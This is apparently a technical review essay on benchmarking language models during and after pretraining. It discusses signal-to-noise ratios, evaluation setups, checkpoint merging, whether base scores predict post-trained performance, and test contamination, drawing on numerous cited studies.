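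A high ratio is only useful if it leads to better decisions. To test whether it does, Heineman and colleagues used DataDecide, a set of models that Ian Magnusson and colleagues published in 2025. DataDecide contains models of several sizes trained on each of 25 datasets, giving 300 pairs of datasets to compare. Decision accuracy is the share of those pairs for which the small and large models agree on the better dataset, and random guessing would give 50 percent. Kendall's tau is the same measure on a different scale, with $\tau = 2 \times \text{decision accuracy} - 1$.

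The next table gives decision accuracy when models with 150 million weights stand in for models with 1 billion. The usual metric is accuracy or, for code, the share of problems solved. The alternative is bits per byte, computed only on the text of the correct answer. The signal-to-noise ratios are for the 1-billion-weight models.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual metric | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual metric | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
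|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Minerva MATH (competition problems) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
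| Average of all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

With the usual metrics, the two mathematics benchmarks are no more accurate than chance at this size, because models this small solve so few of the problems that their rankings are mostly luck. A developer who averages all 30 benchmarks would pick the dataset that gives better results at the larger size in 77 percent of the pairs, and one who uses ARC Easy alone would do so in 93 percent. Decision accuracy counts every pair equally, so some of the mistakes will be between datasets that are almost equally good, where the wrong choice makes little difference. These figures also cover only the step from 150 million to 1 billion weights, and the models developers release are usually much larger.

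Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.791 with decision accuracy, so it accounts for about 63 percent of the variation. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated well with decision accuracy. The correlation is probably a little overstated, because Heineman and colleagues tried more than 20 measures of spread and chose the one with the highest correlation. In their appendix comparing those measures, the chosen one accounts for 57 percent of the variation. HellaSwag is a clear exception, because switching to bits per byte barely changed its ratio but raised its decision accuracy by 21 points.

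A benchmark with more questions can still be noisier. Scores on AutoBencher, a set of about 30,000 questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles, fluctuated more between checkpoints than scores on a sample of 300 questions from ARC Easy. A confidence interval calculated from the number of questions would not account for this fluctuation, because the model changes from one checkpoint to the next.

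The best choice of benchmarks also depends on the size of the model. The signal-to-noise ratio for SocialIQA fell from 8.7 at 1.5 billion weights to 2.0 at 32 billion, while the ratio for a 500-problem version of Minerva MATH rose from 0.9 at 1.5 billion to 4.5 at 7 billion. For the larger sizes, Heineman and colleagues had to measure signal on models from different developers, which differ in more than their data, so the ratios at those sizes are less useful for choosing between datasets.

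### How the evaluation setup changes the ranking

After choosing a benchmark, the developer still has to decide how to run it. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, from the University of Oslo, applies monotonicity, non-randomness and ranking consistency to complete evaluation setups. The team used 26 models that differed only in their training data, each with 2 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. They tested 11 checkpoints of each model on a total of 80 tasks, comparing 1,488 setups for multiple-choice tasks alone.

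One pair of setups, both with five solved examples in the prompt, shows how much can depend on these choices:

| Choice | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Cloze (full answer text) | Lettered |
| Metric | Accuracy | Answer probability |
| Correction for answer length | None | Per character |
| Rescaling of task scores | Guessing becomes 0, a perfect score 1 | Every task gets the same mean and spread |
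| Averaging | First within task categories, then across them | Over all tasks equally |

The two setups' rankings of six Norwegian models had a Kendall's tau of −0.6, meaning they agreed on the better model in only 3 of 15 pairs. A model trained on MADLAD-400, a web dataset, came first under setup A and last under setup B. Two models trained on machine-translated text moved from the bottom under A to the top under B. Since the setups differ in five choices, this disagreement is closer to a worst case than to the typical effect of changing one setting.

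To isolate each choice, the Oslo team compared pairs of setups that were identical except for one option. An option's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which it did better, averaged over the three criteria. They repeated the analysis on three larger models, OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B:

| Option | Win rate, 2 billion weights | Win rate, 7 to 9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 93% | 63% |
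| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |
| Cloze format | 76% | 61% |
| Lettered format | 20% | 38% |
| A single prompt template | 37% | 35% |

Answer probability and the cloze format were clearly the best choices for the small models. The drawbacks of accuracy and lettered answers shrink as models grow. On ranking consistency alone, the lettered format went from winning 33 percent of its comparisons to 71 percent. For Norwegian, the larger models did best with the hybrid format.

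The 63 percent win rate for answer probability in larger models probably overstates its advantage. It won only 44 percent of comparisons on monotonicity and 52 percent on ranking consistency, which implies about 93 percent on non-randomness. The non-randomness criterion favors answer probability because its chance level is 0, and any model that writes plausible text gives the correct answer some probability, while accuracy has to exceed the score from guessing. A developer of a larger model who cares mainly about steady progress and stable rankings has little reason to prefer answer probability to accuracy.

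For the small models, prompts with five solved examples did better than prompts with none in 70 percent of comparisons, and examples remained the better choice for the larger models. Using several prompt templates also helped at both sizes. The choice between the mean and the maximum score over the templates mattered less. The maximum did better on non-randomness in 80 percent of 672 comparisons, but partly because the highest of several scores exceeds their mean even when a model is guessing. After only 2 billion training tokens, the maximum was already 3 points above the mean. The mean rose slightly more steadily during training and is the safer choice for following a run.

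These results suggest a reasonable default for small models: five examples, the cloze format, several templates, and answer probability corrected for length. Developers of larger models should recheck these choices, because the setups' overall scores for the small and larger models correlated at 0.66 for Finnish but only 0.30 for Norwegian.

The Oslo team cautions that there is no known best setup to compare against, and that weighting the three criteria differently could change the recommendations. They could compare answer formats only in Finnish and Norwegian, and tasks with written answers only in Norwegian. The three larger models differ in design, data and training length, so the team calls the differences between small and larger models suggestive. I see another gap in the design, which is that none of the three criteria tests whether a setup picks the data that will work best in a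 larger model. Decision accuracy measures this, so it is more direct evidence for a developer choosing data.

### Ways to reduce the noise

Removing the noisiest parts of a benchmark can make it more useful. Heineman and colleagues ranked the subjects in MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio and added them one at a time, starting with the best. A subset of 16 subjects had a higher ratio than the full benchmark and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percent. For AutoBencher, a subset of six subjects raised it by 5 percent.

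They suspected that low-ratio subjects contain bad questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5 percent of the questions contain errors, 10 were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. MMLU has 57 subjects, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven, which makes this fairly weak evidence that bad questions cause the low ratios. Dropping subjects also changes what the exam covers, and a developer who needs to measure a model's knowledge of law or medicine may have to keep a noisy subject.

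Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints is simpler and doesn't change the benchmark. When Heineman and colleagues averaged the bits-per-byte scores of both the small and the large models this way, decision accuracy for the 30-benchmark average rose from 68.9 to 71.3 percent. Accuracy on individual benchmarks mostly changed by a point or less, and on several it fell slightly. A moving average also improved mid-training predictions of the models' final order at almost every step they tested.

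Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, average the weights instead of the scores. They combine the most recent $N$ checkpoints into one model and evaluate that, while training continues from the latest unmerged checkpoint. If each checkpoint's weights contain random noise with variance $\Sigma$, and the average correlation between the noise in different checkpoints is $\bar\rho$, the merged weights have noise with variance

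$$\frac{\Sigma}{N}\left[1 + (N-1)\bar\rho\right]$$

Merging five uncorrelated checkpoints removes 80 percent of the variance, but a correlation of 0.5 reduces this to 40 percent. Wang and colleagues expect little correlation because their checkpoints are billions of tokens apart.

Kendall's tau between the order of the checkpoints and the order of their scores is another measure of monotonicity. Merging four checkpoints raised it on 13 of 14 benchmarks. On RACE, a reading test, it rose from 0.24 to 0.75, but on MMLU it fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Some of this smoothness comes from overlap, because neighboring merged models share three of their four checkpoints. Merging more checkpoints didn't always raise tau further. On HumanEval, it was 0.45 without merging, 0.79 with eight checkpoints and 0.39 with twelve.

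A merged model can also score higher than every checkpoint that went into it. Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the merged model approximates what the run would achieve if the developer lowered the learning rate at that point. Developers can therefore use merging to compare two runs, as long as they treat both the same way. A team that plans to give testers a particular checkpoint still needs that checkpoint's own score.

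The method's second part scores written answers by pass@k. Compared with taking the most probable token at each step, pass@16 raised tau from 0.55 to 0.72 on GSM8K and from 0.61 to 0.81 on MBPP. Pass@k makes the signal less reliable on multiple-choice questions, because four random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 68 percent of the time. On CMMLU, a Chinese exam, tau fell from 0.91 to 0.30 with pass@4.

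Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower sampling variance, but that explains it only for easier questions. They drew 16 answers per question, and pass@16 counts a question as solved if any of them is right. Compared with scoring a single attempt, this reduces the variance from 0.21 to 0.003 for a question the model solves in 30 percent of attempts, but raises it from 0.05 to 0.25 for one it solves in 5 percent. The benefit on hard questions more likely arises because pass@16 magnifies progress. If the success rate per attempt rises from 5 to 6 percent, pass@16 rises from 56 to 63 percent, which is a larger increase relative to the noise.

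In a separate experiment, 12 small models were trained with different learning-rate schedules and then fine-tuned in the same way. When the models were scored on one answer per question, fine-tuning reversed the order of 33 of the 66 pairs, so the earlier ranking predicted the later one no better than chance. With pass@16, it reversed 15, but pass@16 requires generating 16 answers per question, which is a lot for a quick check.

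Using merging and pass@16 together on the largest model, with 8 billion weights, raised the average tau over four benchmarks from 0.65 to 0.81. Merging alone gave 0.73 and pass@16 alone 0.72. The uncertainty is considerable. For HumanEval on the 1-billion-weight model, tau rose from 0.13 (95 percent confidence interval −0.31 to 0.57) to 0.49 (0 to 0.89). Merging is the better first step for most developers, since it needs no extra answers from the model.

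### Stable scores for narrow skills

The Oslo team acknowledges that a check can satisfy all three criteria and still capture a narrow capability or miss differences in data that matter later. A score for how reliably models close quotation marks, for example, might rise smoothly, exceed chance and rank the models consistently, but it would be a poor basis for choosing training data.

Decision accuracy compares small and large models on the same benchmark and metric, so it can't show whether a better score in bits per byte means a better ability to solve problems. The 90 percent for Minerva MATH in bits per byte means that both sizes usually agree on which data makes the written solutions more predictable. That data may also help a model solve problems, or it may just contain more text in the style of the solutions. A developer who relies on bits per byte should confirm the choice of data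 on a larger model that can solve some of the problems.

Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition*, made this concern part of a contest. They invited researchers to design early tests of scientific knowledge and supplied checkpoints of models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion weights, covering the first 200 billion tokens of training. The total score has three weighted parts:

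$$\text{score} = 0.5\,S_{\text{signal}} + 0.1\,S_{\text{ranking}} + 0.4\,S_{\text{knowledge}}$$

A test earns points on the signal part when its curves rise steadily and smoothly. For the ranking part, the organizers take two model designs of the same size, see which is ahead between 100 and 200 billion tokens, and measure how often it is still ahead later, up to 1 trillion. For the knowledge part, they compare a model trained on educational web pages, code and mathematics with one trained only on general web text, and give a test more points the further the first model outscores the second. The organizers kept the later checkpoints and the web-only model hidden so that participants couldn't tailor their tests to them.

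Yagoubi and colleagues found that HellaSwag gave a useful signal early in training, but that the two kinds of data led to similar scores. A cloze version of MMLU clearly distinguished the two, with the knowledge-rich data leading to higher scores. A developer who used only HellaSwag would have wrongly concluded that the choice of data made little difference.

The knowledge part also has a weakness, since it assumes the first model wins because it knows more. A test written in textbook language could favor that model because it has read more textbook-like text. Asking for the same facts in everyday language would help tell the two explanations apart.

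## Whether checkpoint scores predict the finished model

Developers who compare two checkpoints usually want to know whether the one that scores higher will also be better after post-training. Decision accuracy doesn't cover post-training, so the direct test is to post-train both checkpoints in the same way and compare the results.

Write $s$ for a checkpoint's score and $g$ for the points that post-training adds on the same test. A finishes ahead of B when

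$$s_A - s_B > g_B - g_A$$

If model A scores higher than model B before post-training, it will stay ahead afterwards only if its lead is larger than any extra gain B makes. Post-training rarely closes a gap of 20 points, which may separate models from different developers. But late checkpoints of one run may be only half a point apart, so a small difference in gains can reverse their order.

### Twenty-three checkpoints of one run

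*No Second Run*, the report on 801-30B-A3B, comes closest to this test. Shanghai Innovation Institute and Xinxu AI trained the model on 11.8 trillion tokens. It has 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The team fine-tuned copies of 23 checkpoints on the same 6.33 billion tokens, with about 2 billion each of mathematics, science and code and a smaller set of instruction-following examples. They averaged each checkpoint's scores on 22 benchmarks before fine-tuning and on 13 afterwards. The first 13 checkpoints went through the data twice because early checkpoints follow instructions poorly. The other 10 went through it once, and the team ranked the two groups separately.

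| | Earlier group | Later group |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 13 | 10 |
| Pretraining tokens (trillions) | 2.1 to 7.0 | 7.5 to 11.5 |
| Passes through the fine-tuning data | 2 | 1 |
| Rank correlation: score before and score after | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Rank correlation: pretraining tokens and score after | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The paper reports the first pair of correlations, and the second pair can be calculated from its published scores. A developer would have ranked both groups almost perfectly without the benchmarks by preferring the checkpoint with more pretraining.

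The 0.80 correlation for the earlier group is also largely due to the group's wide range of training, since it includes checkpoints trained on 2 trillion tokens and others trained on 7 trillion. The six latest checkpoints in that group had base scores within 0.65 points of each other, and their rank correlation is about −0.55, so higher base scores tended to go with lower scores after fine-tuning. Six checkpoints are too few to establish a reversal, but the base scores did not help in choosing among them.

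In the same data, the average base score twice leveled off while the average score after fine-tuning kept rising. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the base score stayed near 61 while the fine-tuned score rose from 65.3 to 66.8. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion, the base score stayed around 65 while the fine-tuned score rose from 70.5 to 72.9. A team that looked only at base scores might have stopped the run or changed its training data unnecessarily.

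The plateaus have at least two possible explanations. The benchmarks differed before and after fine-tuning, and the second set may have left more room for improvement. The learning rate was also constant over both stretches, and fine-tuning may have revealed progress that a lower rate would have shown, much as merging checkpoints does. Scoring merged checkpoints on the same 13 benchmarks would help distinguish between the two.

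The team fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so they could not measure how much the result varies with the training seed. The variation is probably small compared with the overall trend, since noisy results would not have followed the amount of pretraining so closely. It could still explain differences between neighbouring checkpoints, such as the fall from 72.5 to 72.0 between steps 300,000 and 330,000.

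### When more pretraining gives a worse result

The rule of preferring the latest checkpoint has exceptions. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 on small tasks in which copying a pattern gives the wrong answer. In one task, the prompt contains solved sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. Continuing the pattern gives 4, but the correct answer is 8. The version of OLMo 3 with 32 billion weights got 81 percent of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 82 percent after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ten common datasets were stable over the same pretraining run.

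To see whether these swings matter later, Wen and colleagues took a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well on the small tasks and one at 4.9 trillion that did consistently badly. They fine-tuned both on mathematics and tested them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3 percent and the later one 29.8 percent. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned both on general instructions with a small share of safety examples, and the earlier checkpoint resisted attempts to make it produce harmful answers considerably better. It also did better on these tests than the checkpoints from the end of pretraining and from the end of the further training stage that followed.

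Wen and colleagues chose these two checkpoints as extremes, so the 6.5-point difference between them is larger than normal for neighbouring checkpoints. GPQA is also small, and if they used its main set of 448 questions, the sampling error on the difference would be about 3 points. But they fine-tuned more checkpoints around these two, and the one at 4.5 trillion tokens was still the best, so the result is less likely to be luck.

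This finding is compatible with the steady improvement in *No Second Run*. The swings on different tasks mostly don't coincide. Even between two datasets of positive and negative reviews, the correlation of checkpoints' scores was only 0.43. An average over 13 benchmarks can therefore rise smoothly while scores for single abilities rise and fall. A developer who cares about one ability, such as how well training in mathematics carries over to science, has more reason to test several checkpoints. Merging five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

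The other exception is very long pretraining, which can make a model worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion weights. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was more than 2 percent worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They call this catastrophic overtraining and argue that longer pretraining makes the model more sensitive to any change in its weights, so the same fine-tuning does more damage to what it has already learned.

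OLMo-1B had trained on roughly 2,000 tokens per weight by the earlier of those checkpoints. 801-30B-A3B finished with about 400, counting all its weights, and the OLMo 3 checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens had about 140. Overtraining is therefore a more obvious risk for small models trained for a very long time, although the point at which it starts probably also depends on the fine-tuning. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models with 1 and 4 billion weights through every stage and found diminishing returns from excessive pretraining. Diminishing returns are a weaker result than harm, but they still mean a developer can't assume that extra tokens are worth their cost.

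### Base scores that did predict later results

Base scores predict the ranking after fine-tuning much better when the gaps between them are larger. *No Second Run* also applied its fine-tuning recipe to six base models from different developers, with average base scores from 55.7 to 76.7. Their order on the 13 general benchmarks stayed the same after fine-tuning. The order changed on five tests of long documents, factual knowledge and learning from new material in the prompt, where NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning fell from third place to last. *OpenDataArena* (2025) also reports a stable ranking across many fine-tuning datasets. Qwen3 8B had the highest median score in all five subject areas, followed by Qwen2.5 7B, and Llama 3.1 8B was generally last.

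The choice of test for the base model matters more when the finished model must do work very different from answering exam questions. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten base models with their released, post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Base models can't operate the tools this test requires, so they score close to zero when tested on it directly.

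Yu and colleagues instead start from a recorded session in which a strong model completed a repair. They replay the session, rerun the software's tests after every change to the code, and find the first change that makes the tests pass. They then give a base model everything in the session before that change and measure the probability the model assigns to the change, in bits per byte.

| Test of the base model | Rank correlation with SWE-bench Verified after post-training |
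|---|---|
| HumanEval (single Python functions) | −0.39 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.09 |
| RepoBench (completing code within a project) | 0.83 |
| Bits per byte on all steps of the sessions | 0.92 |
| Bits per byte on the decisive step only | 0.96 |

With only ten models, a correlation of −0.39 is compatible with no relation, so HumanEval is better described as uninformative here than as misleading. The evidence for using the decisive step over all steps is also modest, since the advantage comes largely from two pairs of models that swapped ranks. The difference between short programs and realistic repair sessions is much larger, and it held when Yu and colleagues took the sessions from a different benchmark than the one they were predicting.

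The released models differ in post-training as well as pretraining, so Yu and colleagues separated the two by giving three of the base models identical fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models scored 28.5, 53.1 and 61.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, the same order as the released versions and the bits-per-byte scores. This supports their interpretation, though three models with gaps this wide are easy to rank.

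Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, had similar success with open-ended answers. They found that base models' scores on knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU correlated only weakly with post-trained models' scores on HealthBench, a test of medical advice. They instead gave each base model two answers of similar length, one that met every criterion in a checklist and one written to break between one and five of them. The model got a point if it gave the better answer a higher probability. On complex instructions, this score had a correlation of 0.91 with the post-trained models' results.

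The models in that comparison range from 4 billion to 1 trillion weights. Larger models tend to be better at both judging and writing answers, so size must account for some of the correlation. But size can't explain another result, in which a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model did better on the test than a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model and was also better after reinforcement learning.

None of these comparisons involves neighbouring checkpoints of one run, but they suggest that a developer should test the base model on something that resembles the finished model's work. They also suggest that the probabilities the base model assigns to good examples of that work can predict the finished model's performance when a general exam does not.

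### What an existing post-trained model adds

In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) studied two base models with 1.5 billion weights and 18 versions of them given further training, mostly reinforcement learning by different groups. For each version, Duan measured how much the success rate had risen on mathematics problems that its base model solved in fewer than one attempt in ten.

The different versions of a base model largely agreed on which problems improved. A single existing version also predicted the gains of a new one better than any measurement on the base model:

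| Predictor of a new version's gains | First base model | Second base model |
|---|---|---|
| One existing version from another group | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Best measurement on the base model | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| One existing version, separate baselines | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Best measurement on the base model, separate baselines | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Every gain is a difference from the base model's success rate. If Duan overestimates that rate on a problem, every version's gain on it looks too small, which makes the versions seem to agree more than they do. In the last two rows, using separate samples of the base model removes this shared error. The existing version is still the better predictor, but by a smaller margin for both base models.

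These figures show which problems will improve, and Duan did not use them to choose between checkpoints. They also depend on the base model, since the problems that improved for one base were only weakly related to those that improved for the other (a correlation of 0.25). Nobody has shown that the pattern stays the same as pretraining continues, so the results of post-training an early checkpoint may not predict what post-training will do for later ones.

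Duan's most useful result for checkpoint selection is that final accuracy was about twice as predictable as gain, partly because final accuracy reflects how good the model was to begin with. Measurements available before training accounted for 54 and 58 percent of the predictable variation in final accuracy, but 30 and 24 percent of the predictable variation in gains. Consistent with the inequality at the start of the section, base scores help compare models that start far apart, but the order of neighbouring checkpoints depends mostly on gains, which are harder to predict.

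### Brief fine-tuning as a test

If gains are hard to predict, a developer can measure them by briefly fine-tuning each candidate and testing the result. For a fair comparison, the data, number of steps, learning rate and test settings must be the same for every candidate.

One pass through the data in *No Second Run* uses 6.33 billion tokens, or about 0.05 percent of the pretraining total. The 23 checkpoints needed 36 passes, or roughly 230 billion tokens, which is 2 percent of pretraining. These figures exclude the later tests, in which the models write long answers. Yu and colleagues' recipe used 16.8 billion tokens per model. With this much compute per test, a developer can test a checkpoint every few weeks, but not every saved copy. It makes sense to use probabilities on suitable text for the frequent checks and to fine-tune only the few checkpoints that a decision depends on.

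The result can change with the length of the fine-tuning. *No Second Run* describes a model's progress by a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$s(N) = b + k \log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}$$

Here $N$ is the number of fine-tuning steps, $N_0$ is the number at the first measurement, $b$ is the score at that point, and $k$ is the gain for each tenfold increase in steps. Suppose model A starts 6 points ahead of model B, but B gains 3 more points than A per tenfold increase. B catches up after two such increases, at $100N_0$ steps, so A scores higher in any shorter test.

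Something similar happened on BFCL, a test of whether a model calls software tools correctly. After 55 steps, 801-30B-A3B scored 31.3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 40.0. From step 697 onwards, 801-30B-A3B was ahead at every step where both were measured, and it finished at 48.7 to Qwen3's 46.3. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, Qwen3 still scored zero after 120 steps, so a short test would not have shown how it would develop.

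The score also depends on the pretraining data. 801-30B-A3B's pretraining included recorded sessions of models repairing software, which probably explains part of its lead on SWE-bench Pro. A developer who adds material resembling the fine-tuning data late in pretraining can raise the test score without improving the model for other purposes. Repeating the test with a second fine-tuning recipe that uses different data would help detect this. *No Second Run* also warns that introducing such data too early can use up some of the improvement that post-training would otherwise bring.

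Fine-tuning can also erase the differences between pretrained models. Großer, Heuer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training*, tested 27 models with 16 million weights, whose perplexities on held-out text ranged from 89 to 384. After full fine-tuning on GLUE, an older collection of language tasks, the models scored between 50.0 and 53.1. Models that started from random weights, with no pretraining, scored about the same (50.9 to 52.6), so these scores can't be used to rank the pretrained models.

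Großer and colleagues also tried training only the final layer. They report a rank correlation of 0.38 between perplexity and the resulting GLUE score and treat this as the more faithful of the two methods. But lower perplexity is better, so a positive correlation means that models with worse perplexity tended to score higher. For full fine-tuning the correlation was −0.25, which is in the right direction but weak. Perplexity measured directly on the GLUE texts had a correlation of 0.93 with the original perplexity, but this is a less demanding test because it compares the same kind of measurement on two sets of text. The models were tiny, so the figures are weak evidence about large ones, but the comparison with untrained models is a sensible check at any size. For a large model, an early checkpoint can replace the untrained one.

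There is still no direct evidence that brief fine-tuning picks the checkpoint that would be best after full post-training. The 801-30B-A3B team used no reinforcement learning and has left full post-training for a later release. To support their recipe, they report that Qwen3's base model, after one pass of fine-tuning, scored higher on 10 of 13 benchmarks than Alibaba's own post-trained version. This shows that the recipe can bring out a good deal of ability, but testing whether it ranks checkpoints correctly would require taking several of them through full post-training.

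### Choosing a checkpoint during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning also produces checkpoints, and the developer has to choose which one to keep. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared three ways of choosing it with simply keeping the last one. The first picks the checkpoint that answers the most held-out questions correctly. The second works without knowing the correct answers. It finds the most common answer to each question among all the checkpoints and picks the checkpoint that most often gives these common answers. The third picks the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out answers.

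They applied these rules to 60 completed runs on mathematics, using about 300 held-out examples, and to 12 new runs on common-sense questions, using 1,024. The table gives the difference from the last checkpoint's accuracy on separate test questions, in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Rule | Mathematics | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Most correct answers | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
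| Most agreement with other checkpoints | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
| Lowest held-out loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

The first two rules beat selection by loss by 0.7 to 1.1 points, but most of that advantage comes from selection by loss doing worse than no selection at all. A model can become more accurate while also becoming more confident in its remaining mistakes, and the loss heavily penalizes that added confidence.

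In the mathematics runs, going from 32 held-out examples to the full set improved the first rule's results by 0.32 points and the second's by 0.29, but neither rule then clearly beat choosing the last checkpoint. Across a slightly larger set of runs, the median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 points. This gap overstates the potential benefit of careful selection, because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

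Chang and colleagues studied short runs of 249 to 756 steps, on models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. For runs like these, a developer should keep the last checkpoint unless another one is clearly better on questions that weren't used to choose it. A longer run could overfit its data and make the last checkpoint a poor choice.

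## Testing on more datasets and prompt templates

During training, a developer mainly needs to know whether the run is on course, and a few fixed tests repeated on every checkpoint can show that. Once the model is finished, the developer wants to know how well it will perform across all the tasks people give it and all the ways they word them. No test contains all of those, so the answer has to come from samples. If $s(d,t)$ is the model's score on dataset $d$ with prompt template $t$, the developer wants

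$$\bar s = \mathbb{E}_{d}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\,[\,s(d,t)\,]$$

which is the average over every relevant dataset and template, but sees $s(d,t)$ for only a few of each.

Adding prompt templates is easier than adding datasets, because a developer can write dozens of wordings for the same question. Datasets take a lot of work to build, so developers mostly use existing ones, which don't represent all uses equally. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 250 tools and resources and found that most were for English and for text. It advises developers to test a model for its intended uses and for some unforeseen misuses, and to design realistic tests instead of using existing ones that fit poorly. A company that wants a model to summarize Polish insurance claims would learn more from testing it on 200 real claims than on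 ten more English exams.

### How much benchmarks disagree

Even benchmarks that seem to test the same skill can rank models differently. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means they agreed on the better of two models about 76 percent of the time. The two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of only 0.55. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, averaged a tau of 0.23 with the other benchmarks, or about 62 percent agreement.

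A developer who tests mathematics with a single dataset learns more about how the model does on that dataset than about its mathematical ability in general. Adding datasets helps, but the developer must then combine the scores.

### Combining scores from different datasets

A model that guesses scores 50 percent on a benchmark with two options per question, 25 percent with four options, and close to zero when it has to write the answer. To put these scores on one scale, developers subtract the chance level $c$ and divide by the remaining range:

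$$s' = \frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

Guessing then scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. This can change which model wins, as in this invented example:

| | Two options | Four options | Plain average | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70% | 60% | 65.0% | 43.3% |
| Model Y | 78% | 51% | 64.5% | 45.3% |

Rescaling doubles differences on the two-option benchmark but multiplies those on the four-option one by only 1.33, so Y's lead on the first now counts for more. Noise grows by the same factors. Rescaling doesn't make two benchmarks equally hard, and errors in the answer key may make a perfect score impossible on one of them.

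The weight given to each benchmark also affects the overall score. Nine of the 24 benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used test language understanding and two test mathematics, so a plain average would give language understanding 37.5 percent of the weight and mathematics 8.3 percent. Averaging within each of their six categories first would give both 16.7 percent. Neither choice is always correct, and a developer who knows what the model is for should set the weights accordingly.

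### Test questions in the training data

Benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in the web text that developers use for pretraining. Suppose 10 percent of a benchmark's questions leaked, and this raises the model's accuracy on those questions from 60 to 95 percent. Its overall score rises by 3.5 points, which is more than the gap between many competing models.

Developers look for leaked test questions by searching the training data for long sequences of words from the test. For GPT-3, OpenAI flagged test questions that shared a run of 13 words with the training data, then compared the score on the remaining questions with the score on the whole test. The search misses translated and reworded copies. It also flags harmless cases, such as a reading test whose passage comes from Wikipedia but whose questions are new.

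Testing a model on text written after its release ensures that the text was not in its training data. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity only on Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and arXiv documents from 2025, because all the models they tested came out before then. Each new generation of models needs newer test text.

### Models that have practiced for the test

A model can also gain an advantage without having seen any of the test questions. If its training data includes many four-option science questions, it will probably do better on a four-option science exam than an equally knowledgeable model that has rarely seen the format. In a 2024 paper, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues called this "training on the test task." It isn't cheating, but it confounds comparisons between models because scores then reflect preparation as well as ability.

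Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the difference by preparing every model equally. They fine-tuned each of the 61 models on up to 50,000 of each benchmark's training questions, then tested it on that benchmark. For each model and benchmark, they tried three learning rates and kept the checkpoint that did best on separate validation questions, which left 1,464 fine-tuned models.

| Agreement between rankings (Kendall's tau) | Tested as released | Fine-tuned first |
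|---|---|---|
| Average over all pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open with the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Benchmarks with perplexity on 2025 text | 0.48 | 0.74 |

After fine-tuning, agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A single factor, which increased with pretraining compute, accounted for 86 percent of the variation in scores, up from 70 percent before fine-tuning. Much of the apparent variety in what models are good at may therefore come from differences in what they were trained on.

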